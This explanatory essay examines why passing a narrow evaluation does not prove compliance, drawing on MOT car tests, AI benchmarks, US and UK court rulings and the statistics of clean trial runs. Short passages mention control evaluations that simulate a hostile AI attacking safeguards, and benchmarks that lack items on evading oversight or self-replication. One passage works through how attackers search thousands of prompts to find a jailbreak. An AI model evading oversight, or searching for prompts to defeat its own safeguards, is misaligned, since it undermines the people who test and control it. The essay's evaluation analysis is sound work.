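# What passing a narrow evaluation shows about compliance with broader legal or safety standards

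## Tests, standards and the step between them

Regulators, courts and companies often have to decide whether a product or action meets a standard when they have only a test result. The test covers one or a few properties, but the standard usually requires much more, so concluding that something complies because it passed depends on claims that the test did not check.

British cars more than three years old need an annual inspection, called the MOT. The tester checks tyres, brakes, lights, suspension and other items against minimum standards, and a car that meets them gets a certificate. But a car with a current certificate can be unlawful to drive. The British government tells motorists in *Check your vehicle is safe to drive* that a vehicle "can be unsafe even if you have a current MOT certificate", and that anyone who drives a vehicle in a dangerous condition risks a fine of up to £2,500,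 a driving ban and three penalty points.

That offence comes from section 40A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. A driver commits it by using a vehicle on a road when its condition, purpose, passengers or load creates a danger of injury to anyone. The section has no exception for drivers with a certificate. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which oversees MOT testing, reminds garages that driving a dangerous vehicle is illegal with or without a current MOT.

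The two rules are compatible because the certificate covers so little. *Car parts checked at an MOT* (2015) says that testers do not look at the condition of the engine, clutch or gearbox. Northern Ireland has its own version of the test. The official guidance there, nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, tells motorists not to treat a certificate as evidence of the car's condition on any day other than the test day, of its general mechanical state, or of full compliance with the law on how vehicles must be built and used.

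An evaluation, or test, is a defined procedure that measures one or more properties of a system or an act. Its threshold is the value that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and a pass is a result on the acceptable side. A standard is the full set of legal or technical requirements that the system or act must meet. Compliance means meeting every requirement that applies.

Meeting a threshold can be necessary for compliance without being sufficient. A car tyre, for example, is unlawful if it has less than 1.6 millimetres of tread. But the tread must also run around the entire tyre and across the middle three-quarters of its width, and the tyre must be free of cuts and defects. A gauge reading of 3 millimetres at one spot does not show whether the tyre meets these other conditions.

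### The five claims

Anyone who argues from a pass to compliance has to accept five claims:

1. The score is reliable, so that a careful repeat of the test would give the same result.
2. The test measures the property that its designers meant it to measure.
3. That property is the one that the requirement demands.
4. The system or act also meets the other requirements of the standard.
5. The system in use is the one that the evaluators tested.

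Any one of these can be false while the other four are true.

MOT results are less reliable than a motorist might expect. In 2023–24 DVSA examiners retested 1,487 randomly chosen vehicles and disagreed with the original result in 13.7% of cases. What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars* reports that 10.7% had passed and should have failed, and 3.0% had failed and should have passed. The magazine presents the 10.7% as a share of the cars that passed, but it is more likely a share of all the cars retested, because the two figures add up to 13.7%. The rate of error among passes would then be somewhat higher. When a system passes a test without meeting the requirement, the result is a false pass. In the extreme case, the tester issues a certificate without ever seeing the vehicle. DVSA treats these "ghost MOTs" as among the most serious offences a tester can commit.

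For AI systems, the conditions for a reliable score are mostly statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three that are together sufficient: the test items are independent of the model (for example, it did not train on them), they are independent random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. The smaller the error the evaluator needs to exclude, the more items the test needs. A score can meet these conditions and still be a poor guide to performance on items from outside that population. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, using the original procedure, image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking held. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a pass, because a pass depends on whether the absolute score meets a fixed threshold, not on how the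 model ranks.

A test is valid to the extent that it measures the property the standard is about. Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compare a model that its developer has tuned to the test with a student who aces an exam without understanding the subject. Scoring is also often narrower than it looks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) gives the example of a task whose product is both a script and the state of the computer after the script runs. If the scorer checks only that the script runs, the score is not evidence about the rest of the product.

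The third claim, that the measured property is the one the requirement demands, causes most trouble where the law uses general terms. Section 40A refers to "a danger of injury", which no instrument can measure directly on a car. The European Union's AI Act also uses general terms. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) turns the Act's technical duties into 43 criteria that software can check, and concludes that nobody can verify such duties until someone chooses explicit numbers for them. It uses eight proxies for fairness in the way a system frames its answers, and acknowledges that these will miss any bias they do not measure. It also describes the failures it found as gaps relative to its own reading of the law, which a court might not share.

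A model that passes one test may still fail other requirements, and much of the AI Act concerns matters that no test of a model covers. For instance, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models must summarise their training data and keep a copyright policy. Other duties concern organisations and their records. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined tools that claim to help firms work out their position under the Act. The tools covered system classification well, but were weaker on duties that require continuing evidence. Only half covered the article on AI literacy, possibly because that duty concerns an organisation rather than a system.

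Finally, a product can change after it is tested. In 1966 a British minister was asked in Parliament about a car that had a certificate but that the police called unroadworthy. He replied that the certificate related to the day of the test and was "not a warranty of condition throughout that period" (Hansard, 1966). An AI product can change in more ways than a car. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes comparing five things between the tested case and the case of use: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. A language model by itself, the same model connected to a legal database, and a memo that a lawyer has corrected are three different objects, even if they are sold under one name.

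### Why the links have to meet

Good evidence for each claim is not quite enough, because the pieces of evidence may concern different things. In an invented case from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the source materials. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. But the product fails to find a controlling precedent in 20% of requests. Neither study detects this, because the benchmark didn't test search and the lawyers were looking for invented cases. A fifth of the final memos therefore go out with a serious defect, even though both findings are sound and together seem to support the memos' quality.

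The prediction can fail in a subtler way even when the two studies match. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on average across several systems. If the best-scoring systems' errors are mostly omissions, which are hard to spot, and the weaker systems' errors are mostly invented citations, which are easy to spot, then the average overstates the share of errors reviewers would catch in the systems a buyer would choose. Predicting that share requires a catch rate for each system, but the study reports only the average.

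Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the measurement theorist Michael Kane's comparison of such an argument to a bridge with several spans, where one failed span can bring the bridge down however solid the others are. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the five claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If they are not, it can be anything from 50% to 90%. When a claim fails, the conclusion is unsupported but may still be true. A car with a ghost MOT, a certificate issued without an inspection, may be in excellent order, but the certificate is not evidence that it is.

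### Passing and failing

Complying with a standard that has several requirements means meeting all of them. A valid failure on one requirement can therefore show noncompliance, but a pass on one doesn't show that the others are met. For example, under the British rules in *Getting an MOT*, a car with a single problem that the tester classes as "dangerous" can't be driven on the road until someone repairs it, even if every other part is sound.

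An argument from failure doesn't need the claim about the other requirements, but it still needs the rest of the chain. The score must be right, and 3.0% of the cars in the DVSA survey had failed when they should have passed. The test must also be no stricter than the law, since a system can fail a strict test and still meet a more lenient legal requirement. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) presents a safety benchmark that records whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, leave something unsafe behind. The paper argues that such a result is evidence of non-compliance only when it can be tied to an operative duty, such as the AI Act's requirement of a quality management system. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, is not enough on its own.

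The same asymmetry appears in tests for dangerous abilities, where the acceptable result is that the model cannot do the task. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of safety evaluation methods, write that an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. They also say that these evaluations give "upper bounds" on risk. The two claims are compatible only if the bound holds just to the extent that the testers brought out everything the model could do.

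Sometimes, however, the law defines compliance as passing the test. Besides the duty not to drive a dangerous car, British drivers have a separate duty to hold a valid MOT, and driving without one can bring a fine of up to £1,000, according to *Getting an MOT*. A driver meets this second duty if and only if the certificate is genuine, current and for that vehicle, whatever the car's condition. Someone whose brakes wore out last week can therefore meet it and still be prosecuted under section 40A. Legislators can also give a pass some legal force without making it the whole requirement, for example through a presumption of compliance or a safe harbour from liability.

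### What AI evaluations examine, and who relies on them

"The model passed its safety evaluation" can refer to at least three different exercises.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it. A behavioural evaluation, which researchers often call a propensity evaluation, measures what the model tends to do. Grey and Segerie illustrate the difference with a model that can write malicious code but does so only when someone explicitly asks. A capability test would detect this ability even if a test of the model's ordinary behaviour showed nothing wrong. Some results could reflect either capability or propensity. A model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may have become more honest, or it may know more.

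An audit of a developer's controls examines the arrangements around a model, including who ran the tests, what access they had, how the firm handled conflicts of interest, and which records an outsider can inspect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends keeping this evidence separate from evidence about the model's behaviour. Good records let others check a claim that a model is safe, but they do not make the model safer. Control evaluations, in which testers attack the safeguards as a hostile AI might, fall between these two kinds of evidence because they test a developer's controls by experiment.

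Developers are the main users of capability results. Grey and Segerie describe company frameworks of 2025 as sets of gates, in which a model had to pass evaluations in areas such as cyber-attack and biological weapons before development continued. Developers use behavioural results instead to decide whether a model's default behaviour is acceptable in a product.

Regulators draw on all three kinds of evidence, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they increasingly base decisions about compliance on benchmark scores. Those scores may not fit the law well. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's rules single out. It found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, and concluded that the benchmarks are not enough on their own as evidence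 of compliance. The finding covers public benchmarks as of 2025, not the private tests that developers run.

A court starts with the duty the law imposes and treats a test result or an audit report as evidence about whether the defendant met it. The minister who answered the 1966 question said that the user of an unroadworthy car was responsible for it, and left the courts to decide whether the circumstances were mitigating.

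Buyers have the least access to the underlying evidence and are the most tempted to read a pass broadly. Hansard (1977) records a request that the government stop sellers of second-hand cars from mentioning MOT certificates in advertisements. The minister refused, but agreed that a buyer should not take a certificate as evidence of the car's current mechanical condition. Sellers of AI products make claims with even less evidence to support them. Vendors of legal-research tools advertised that their products were free of hallucinations, or invented content, because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds recounts that Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in a study published in 2025, and both companies' products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. A law firm considering such a tool would do better to sample its own requests and count the defects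 in the finished memos. That would not show that the model reasons well about law in general, but the firm can decide whether to use it without knowing that.

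## Why finding one right intact does not make an act lawful

An act is lawful only if it breaks none of the rules that apply to it. Finding that it did not breach one rule does not show whether it breached the others, just as a pass on one requirement of a standard does not show whether the rest are met.

Court rulings are useful for studying the inference from "no breach of this rule" to "lawful", because judges usually state which question they are answering and often which ones they are not deciding.

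When two rules conflict, the superior one may displace the other, which then no longer applies. A legislature can also authorise an act in terms that override every other rule. A court that finds an act within such an authorisation has settled that the act is lawful, but few rulings go that far.

### How a ruling can be narrower than "lawful"

A ruling that an act did not violate one right can fail to establish that the act was lawful, for four common reasons. The most familiar is that other sources of law also apply to the act. A constitution, a statute and the common law can all govern the same arrest, and a court that applies the constitution may have no reason to apply the statute.

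A single right can also impose several conditions. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life. A public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed purpose, such as preventing crime. A police force can meet the first condition by publishing clear rules and still fail the second because the rules allow too much interference.

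A ruling also leaves out grounds that nobody argued, because the parties in common-law courts largely choose which questions the court decides. The claimant's lawyers may have omitted a ground because they thought it hopeless, too expensive to argue or a distraction from a better one.

Finally, a claim can fail for lack of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that a breach is more likely than not. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance of a breach, the claimant loses, but a 40% chance of a breach is a poor basis for saying that the defendant complied.

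### Two American police cases

In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the same act was lawful under one source of law and unlawful under another. On 20 February 2003 two police officers in Portsmouth, Virginia, heard over the radio that a man known as "Chubs" was driving with a suspended licence. One of them knew David Lee Moore by that nickname. They stopped his car, confirmed the suspension and arrested him. When they searched him they found 16 grams of crack cocaine and $516 in cash.

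Virginia law did not allow the arrest. The offence carried up to a year in jail, but the officers should have given Moore a summons to appear in court. They could arrest him only if he refused to stop offending, or if they reasonably believed that he would ignore a summons or harm himself or others. A state appeal court found that none of these exceptions applied, and Virginia did not contest the finding. Virginia also never claimed that the arrest fell under a further exception, for places where the local court had approved such arrests in advance. The conclusion that the arrest broke state law therefore rests partly on points that Virginia did not argue.

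Moore asked the trial court to exclude the drugs from evidence. Virginia does not generally exclude evidence that officers obtain by breaking a state statute, so he relied on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. It forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and courts often exclude evidence obtained by violating it. The judge refused, convicted him and sentenced him to five years, with 18 months suspended. A panel of the state's intermediate appeal court overturned the conviction, and the full court restored it. The Virginia Supreme Court then overturned it again, reasoning that the officers should have issued a citation and that the Fourth Amendment does not let officers search someone just because they are issuing a citation.

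The US Supreme Court disagreed. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Scalia wrote for eight of the nine justices that an arrest is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment when officers have probable cause (good grounds) to believe that the person has committed a crime in their presence, even if state law bans the arrest. Because the Constitution permitted the arrest, it also permitted the accompanying search.

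Scalia found no sign in the historical record that the people who ratified the Amendment meant it to include whatever limits legislatures might later enact. He also reasoned that even an arrest that a state forbids stops the offence, makes sure that the suspect comes to court and helps officers preserve evidence. A state may decide that other interests matter more, but choosing a stricter policy does not make the looser one unconstitutional.

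He was also concerned about remedies. Virginia protected drivers from arrest but did not exclude evidence when officers broke the rule. If every breach of state arrest law also violated the Fourth Amendment, states could not offer the extra protection without the federal remedy, and some might drop the protection. Officers would also face a constitutional rule that varied from state to state and was as complicated as the local statute.

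Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. She saw more support for Moore in the historical record than Scalia did. She also disagreed with him about *United States v. Di Re*, a 1948 decision that suppressed evidence after an unlawful arrest. Scalia treated it as an exercise of the Supreme Court's power to supervise federal courts, but Ginsburg pointed out that the opinion never mentioned that power and discussed the Fourth Amendment. She wrote that the arrest and search "violated Virginia law, but did not violate the Fourth Amendment".

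The arrest broke Virginia law, even though the Supreme Court found no constitutional violation. A newspaper could have reported the Court's finding accurately and still left readers thinking the arrest was lawful. The prosecution could use the drugs because Virginia did not exclude evidence as a remedy for the breach, so their use does not show that the arrest was lawful.

The officers in the case did not search Moore when they arrested him because each thought the other had. They discovered the mistake at his hotel room and searched him there. Moore did not argue that the delay violated the Fourth Amendment, so the Supreme Court mentioned it in a footnote and did not rule on that ground.

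Even a finding about one right can be wrong if the court considers too little of the act. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court reviewed a fatal shooting during a 2016 traffic stop near Houston. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired the first of two shots about two seconds later. The federal appeals court considered only the moment of threat and found that Felix had not used excessive force, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

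The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the test. Whether force is reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including the events that led up to it, so a court can't consider only the moment of danger. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether the shooting was reasonable, and the lower courts could still reach the same result using the correct method.

### Live facial recognition in London

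Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to the faces on the list. If the score passes a preset threshold, officers receive an alert, compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. If there is no alert, the system deletes the numbers immediately. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, used the technology 130 times between September 2024 and May 2025 and processed about 1.7 million faces.

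On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer youth worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then applied for judicial review, in which English courts check whether a public body has stayed within its legal powers.

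While the case was pending, the force replaced its policy. The claimants withdrew their original claims, including Thompson's claim about his own stop, under a settlement that included a payment to him. The full hearing concerned the new policy, dated 11 September 2024, which did not exist when officers stopped Thompson. The judges therefore did not decide whether that stop was lawful.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) decided whether the new facial recognition policy had the "quality of law". To have it, rules must be public and understandable, and people must be able to foresee roughly how officials will use them. In particular, the rules must not give officials discretion so broad that its limits depend on what they want. Nobody disputed that the police had the power to use facial recognition or that the policy was public.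 The claimants argued that the policy let officers put the cameras in almost any busy place.

The judges disagreed. The policy allows facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing people, at major events and important infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rate of increase in crime, is in the top quarter for its police district. Each deployment must fit at least one of these uses and follow the rules on who can go on a watchlist, and a senior officer must find it proportionate.

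The claimants' statistical evidence was about how much of the force's area the policy covered, but a policy can be clear or arbitrary whatever the size of the area it covers. Their expert, Martin Utley, estimated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of the force's area, or 62% if he counted only roads and paths. The force's own model put the usable parts of crime hotspots at 7.6% of London. The legal questions did not depend on coverage, so the judges did not need to choose between these figures, and they refused to admit Utley's reports.

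Breadth matters more to proportionality, the test of whether an interference with a right is justified given what it achieves and whom it affects. The judges quoted Lord Sumption, who wrote in an earlier case that proportionality is the only test a court has for deciding how much discretion is too much. But the claimants had said expressly that they were not raising proportionality, even though their most striking evidence was relevant to that argument.

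Holgate and Farbey explained that a court considers the quality of law before proportionality. A policy that lacks this quality violates the right, and the court need not consider anything further. If the policy has it, questions about justification and proportionality may follow, though none did in this case.

### The questions that the judges left open

The claim also left out other sources of law. The claimants did not rely on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality of opportunity. Nor did anyone suggest that the policy broke data protection law, which has its own regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its audits of other forces show that data protection results can differ within one force for two uses of similar technology. Biometric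 Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that the regulator found "reasonable" assurance of compliance in Greater Manchester Police's live facial recognition, but only "limited" assurance in the same force's searches of stored images.

The race discrimination argument is the case's clearest example of a claim that failed for lack of proof. The claimants' barrister said that the policy might lead officers to deploy cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could lack the quality of law, but declined to find that this one did "on the thin submissions advanced before us". It remains unknown whether officers do deploy cameras disproportionately in those areas. The National Physical Laboratory's tests, which nobody challenged, could not have shown this because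 they measured how often the software makes mistakes.

The judges, Holgate and Farbey, also saw signs that the force had reused watchlists. Some lists of more than 10,000 names were exactly the same size, and the judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain this. But the claimants had not pleaded or prepared the point in a way that would support a legal conclusion. In any case, it concerned how officers applied the policy, while the claim was about the policy's terms. For similar reasons, the judges put aside Carlo's evidence about inadequate signs and about officers stopping people who had covered their faces.

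### What the police said about the ruling

In the Metropolitan Police press release *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the judgment confirmed that the force was "acting lawfully". In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, he said that "our use of live facial recognition is lawful" and that the ruling showed fairness, accuracy and accountability "were part of the design from the beginning".

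These statements go further than the judgment does. The judges ruled on a policy and declined to examine complaints about its use. They had no equality claim before them, so they did not decide whether the force had met its equality duty. The phrase "from the beginning" is also hard to reconcile with the history. As Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* recounts, the Commissioner had conceded that the earlier policy was unclear in places and might seem to give officers more freedom than he intended.

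Some press accounts were just as broad. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* reported that the force "did not break human rights and privacy law by scanning faces in public". The judges' wording may have encouraged this. They concluded that the claimants' human rights "have not been breached" under Articles 8, 10 and 11, the last two of which protect expression and assembly. Because the judges had already recorded that nobody was raising proportionality, the sentence can only mean that the policy did not breach these rights in the way the claimants alleged. Read out of context, it seems to cover proportionality too. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a press summary, repeats the judges' conclusion but states that only the full judgment is authoritative.

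William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, argued on the media-law blog Inforrm that the legality of the policy now rests on an incomplete analysis. He says the case left open necessity, discrimination, the reuse of watchlists and permanent cameras. He attributes much of this to the claimants' submissions, which he found surprisingly narrow, and he calls their weak discrimination argument a missed opportunity. His list is accurate, but it doesn't show that the policy would have failed on any of these points, and he doesn't claim that it would. For example, the force had prepared an equality impact assessment, which might have satisfied a court that examined the equality duty.

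### Bridges: winning on proportionality and losing the case

An earlier facial recognition case shows that the police can win on one ground and still have acted unlawfully. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of the technology. The Court of Appeal rejected his proportionality argument. It reasoned that the effect on him was negligible, because he was not on a watchlist and no officer had stopped him, and that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight.

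The force could truthfully have announced that the Court of Appeal had found no disproportionate interference with his privacy, but it lost the case. Its policies did not say clearly who could go on a watchlist, and one category was just "other persons where intelligence is required". The policies also had no criteria for where officers could use the cameras.

The Court of Appeal found two further breaches. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the equality duty required. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

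| Question | *Bridges* (2020), South Wales | *Thompson and Carlo* (2026), London |
|---|---|---|
| Did the policy have the quality of law? | Police lost | Police won |
| Was the interference proportionate? | Police won | Not raised |
| Did the force meet the equality duty? | Police lost | Not raised |
| Was the data protection impact assessment adequate? | Police lost | Not raised |

The two police wins do not together show that a British court has approved facial recognition on both quality of law and proportionality, because the findings concern different forces, policies and people. Bridges walked past a camera, whereas officers detained Thompson and threatened him with arrest. A finding that the effect on Bridges was negligible does not establish whether the treatment of someone in Thompson's position was proportionate. Combining the two wins repeats the error in Reynolds's example of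 the legal-research product, where two sound studies did not support a conclusion about the final memos.

The Metropolitan Police also had an advantage over South Wales Police. *AI and Policing*, a post on the information-law blog Panopticon, points out that the London force could read the *Bridges* judgment before revising its policy, so it knew exactly what had troubled the Court of Appeal. The new policy answers the questions of who and where in detail. Judicial review should lead public bodies to correct such defects. But a policy written to meet the criticisms in *Bridges* is likely to do better on those points than on questions its drafters weren't considering.

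### Permanent cameras and the appeal

Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* contrasts the wider approach in *Bridges* with the 2026 judges' repeated refusal to consider hypothetical cases. For example, the claimants asked the court to consider permanent cameras, which the force had already installed in part of Croydon, in south London. The judges called this speculation and left the matter for a future case.

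SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras in a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. The force has since planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to the same article. LBC's *Smile! You're on facial recognition* reports that installation on Oxford Street was likely in December. Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras* describes a 12-month contract to supply, install and maintain fixed cameras. The force can extend the contract for up to another year.

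Much of the High Court's reasoning could also apply to these cameras. The force says it turns them on only when officers are present and uses signs to tell the public about them. If the same rules on watchlists and locations govern fixed cameras, those rules are as clear for a camera on a lamppost as for one on a van.

Proportionality is harder to judge. LBC reports that about half a million people visit Oxford Street each day, slightly more than passed the Croydon cameras during the whole pilot. Under the Metropolitan Police's policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal gave no extra weight to the number of people affected when it assessed the effect on one person. Whoever authorises the Oxford Street cameras will have to apply the policy without a ruling on how it works at that scale.

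Thompson has said he will seek to appeal against the ruling, and Big Brother Watch is raising money to fund it. An appeal on the same ground would again be about the quality of law, so proportionality would still be undecided if he lost. If he won, the policy would be unlawful whether or not it was proportionate. Parliament may act first, since the government has consulted on a legal framework for police facial recognition, although LBC reported that the government had not yet published its response.

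### Absence of a prohibition

A court can check an act against every relevant prohibition without finding that the actor was entitled to do it. In 2008 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. In its 2010 advisory opinion, the court interpreted this as asking whether any applicable rule prohibited the declaration, and concluded by ten votes to four that the declaration did not violate international law.

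The judges said they were not deciding whether Kosovo had a right to declare independence. An act can break no law without being the exercise of a right. The difference matters in practice because a right usually places duties on others, and the absence of a prohibition does not. Other states could still disagree about whether Kosovo was a state and whether to recognise it, because the court had left those questions undecided too. Judge Simma, who voted with the majority that the declaration did not violate international law, criticised the court's approach for treating whatever international law does not prohibit as permitted. He thought the court could have given the General Assembly a fuller answer.

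"Lawful" is ambiguous even when the list of prohibitions is complete. It can mean that an act broke no rule or that the law positively supports it. If a police force calls its use of a technology lawful after a court rejects a challenge, listeners may think the law positively supports that use, when the court has not fully established even that the use broke no rule.

### What a failed challenge does settle

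A good objection to this argument is that no act could be called lawful if the word required a ruling on every conceivable ground. Courts exist to decide disputes, and no court could examine every rule that might apply to an act. Holgate and Farbey wrote that their function was to determine the questions raised in the pleaded claim, and they criticised the parties for wasting time on irrelevant evidence.

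Public bodies also have to act without waiting for such a ruling. English courts generally treat an official decision as valid until a court sets it aside. A force that has published a policy, defended it successfully and had no adverse finding on any other ground may keep using it. In this practical sense the Commissioner's claim is reasonable, and the next challenger bears the burden of showing otherwise.

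That challenger may be too late, because judicial review claims normally have to begin promptly, and within three months at most. The rule in *Henderson v Henderson* (1843) can also stop the same parties from bringing a later claim on points that they could and should have raised in the earlier one. Even when a court finds unlawful conduct, it can refuse a remedy under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been the same. The Metropolitan Police argued for such a refusal in case the court found the policy defective, but the judges did not need to decide the point.

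All these rules serve purposes other than deciding whether the act was lawful. Time limits let public bodies plan, and the bar on second claims protects defendants from having to fight the same dispute twice. Where the rules prevent Thompson and Carlo from raising a point, no court has decided that point in the force's favour, and someone whom officers stop next year could raise it about that stop.

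A finding of compliance differs from a ruling that merely ends a case in what would contradict it. Suppose a later claimant proved that the police were choosing locations in a way that discriminated by race and breached the equality duty. The 2026 judges could still have been right on the evidence and arguments they had, but a finding that the force's use of facial recognition complied with every applicable rule would have been wrong. The same would be true if a later court ruled that the Oxford Street cameras were disproportionate. Legislators can make compliance with a regulator's rules a defence to some claims, but that takes a statute, and a failed lawsuit does not have the same effect.

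The policy upheld in *Thompson and Carlo* itself requires an authorising officer to decide before each deployment whether it is proportionate in all the circumstances, and to refuse permission if it is not. A police lawyer advising on a proposed Oxford Street deployment could cite the case to show that the September 2024 rules are clear, but the officer would still have to decide whether that deployment was proportionate.

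## How much a passing result says about the thing measured

The judges in *Thompson and Carlo* did not have to decide how often the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software picks out the wrong person. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, had tested the software and recorded no false matches at the setting the force now uses. Zero errors is a pass by almost any rule, but how much it shows about the true error rate depends mainly on the number of trials, which often needs to be much larger than people expect.

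### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. The chance of one clean trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so an evaluator who sees one can reject the values of p that would have made it improbable. By convention, improbable means a chance below 5%. The highest failure rate that the evaluator can't reject is the solution of

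(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than about 30 trials, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not rejected | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

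A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate near 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a product that handles a million requests daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the same claim requires about 474,000 trials in total.

These limits hold at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a true failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of the rate, and a system with 300 clean trials may never fail at all.

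### Trials that are not like use

The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. An evaluator might produce 300 questions by rewording each of 30 originals in ten ways. If the rewording never changes whether the model fails, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. If it sometimes does, the limit is between the two.

The trials must also be a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. A system that passes every trial on short, polite questions could still have any failure rate on long documents.

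Adversarial users violate both assumptions because they look for inputs that fail. Suppose 1 in 10,000 possible prompts gets a model to give instructions it should refuse. A test of 300 random prompts has a 97% chance of finding none. An attacker who uses software to try 30,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and an attacker who learns from near misses will need fewer. The attacker can then reuse the prompt or publish it, and the failure rate among people who copy it may be close to 100%.

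The failure rate in use depends on who the users are, and no number of random trials can establish a limit on what attackers can achieve. Evaluators can hire skilled attackers instead. If those attackers fail, the result is evidence about people with the same skill, time and budget, but evaluators can't use the rule of three to convert it into a failure rate.

### What a pass adds to what was already known

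The probability that a system complies, given that it passed, also depends on how often non-compliant systems pass and on how likely compliance was before the test. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(compliant | pass) = P(pass | compliant) × P(compliant) ÷ P(pass)

In a hypothetical group of 200 systems, 100 are compliant, and 95 of those pass a test. If 60 of the 100 non-compliant systems also pass, a system that passed has a 95 in 155 chance of being compliant, or 61%. If only 5 of the non-compliant systems pass, the chance is 95%.

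Compliant systems do equally well on a lenient test and a strict one, so an evaluator has to run a test on systems known to be defective to find out which kind it is. How much a pass shows also depends on how common compliance is. If only one system in ten is compliant, a pass on the lenient test raises the probability that a system is compliant from 10% to 15%, and a pass on the strict test raises it to 68%.

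A test can catch most of the worst systems and still pass many that fall well short of the standard. If the standard allows one failure in 5,850 uses and the test requires 300 trials without a failure, a system that just meets the standard has about a 95% chance of passing. A system that fails about ten times as often, once in 590 uses, still has about a 60% chance. One that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance.

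Repeating a lenient test helps only if its mistakes are independent. If 60% of non-compliant systems pass the test, five independent passes would raise a 50% chance of compliance to 91%. But if a system passes because the test doesn't check for its defect, it will pass every time, and the later passes add no evidence. Failing the lenient test is much stronger evidence of non-compliance than passing it is of compliance. Out of 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant systems, 5 compliant and 40 non-compliant ones fail, so a system that fails has an 89% chance of being non-compliant.

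### "No significant difference" and no difference

To check requirements about equal treatment, evaluators compare error rates between groups and usually test whether the difference is statistically significant. They assume there is no real difference (the null hypothesis) and calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one they saw. If this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%, they call the difference significant.

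A p-value above 5% may mean that the groups are alike or that the study was too small to detect the difference between them. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% or 90%. If the power is 15%, the study will usually find nothing significant whether or not the difference exists.

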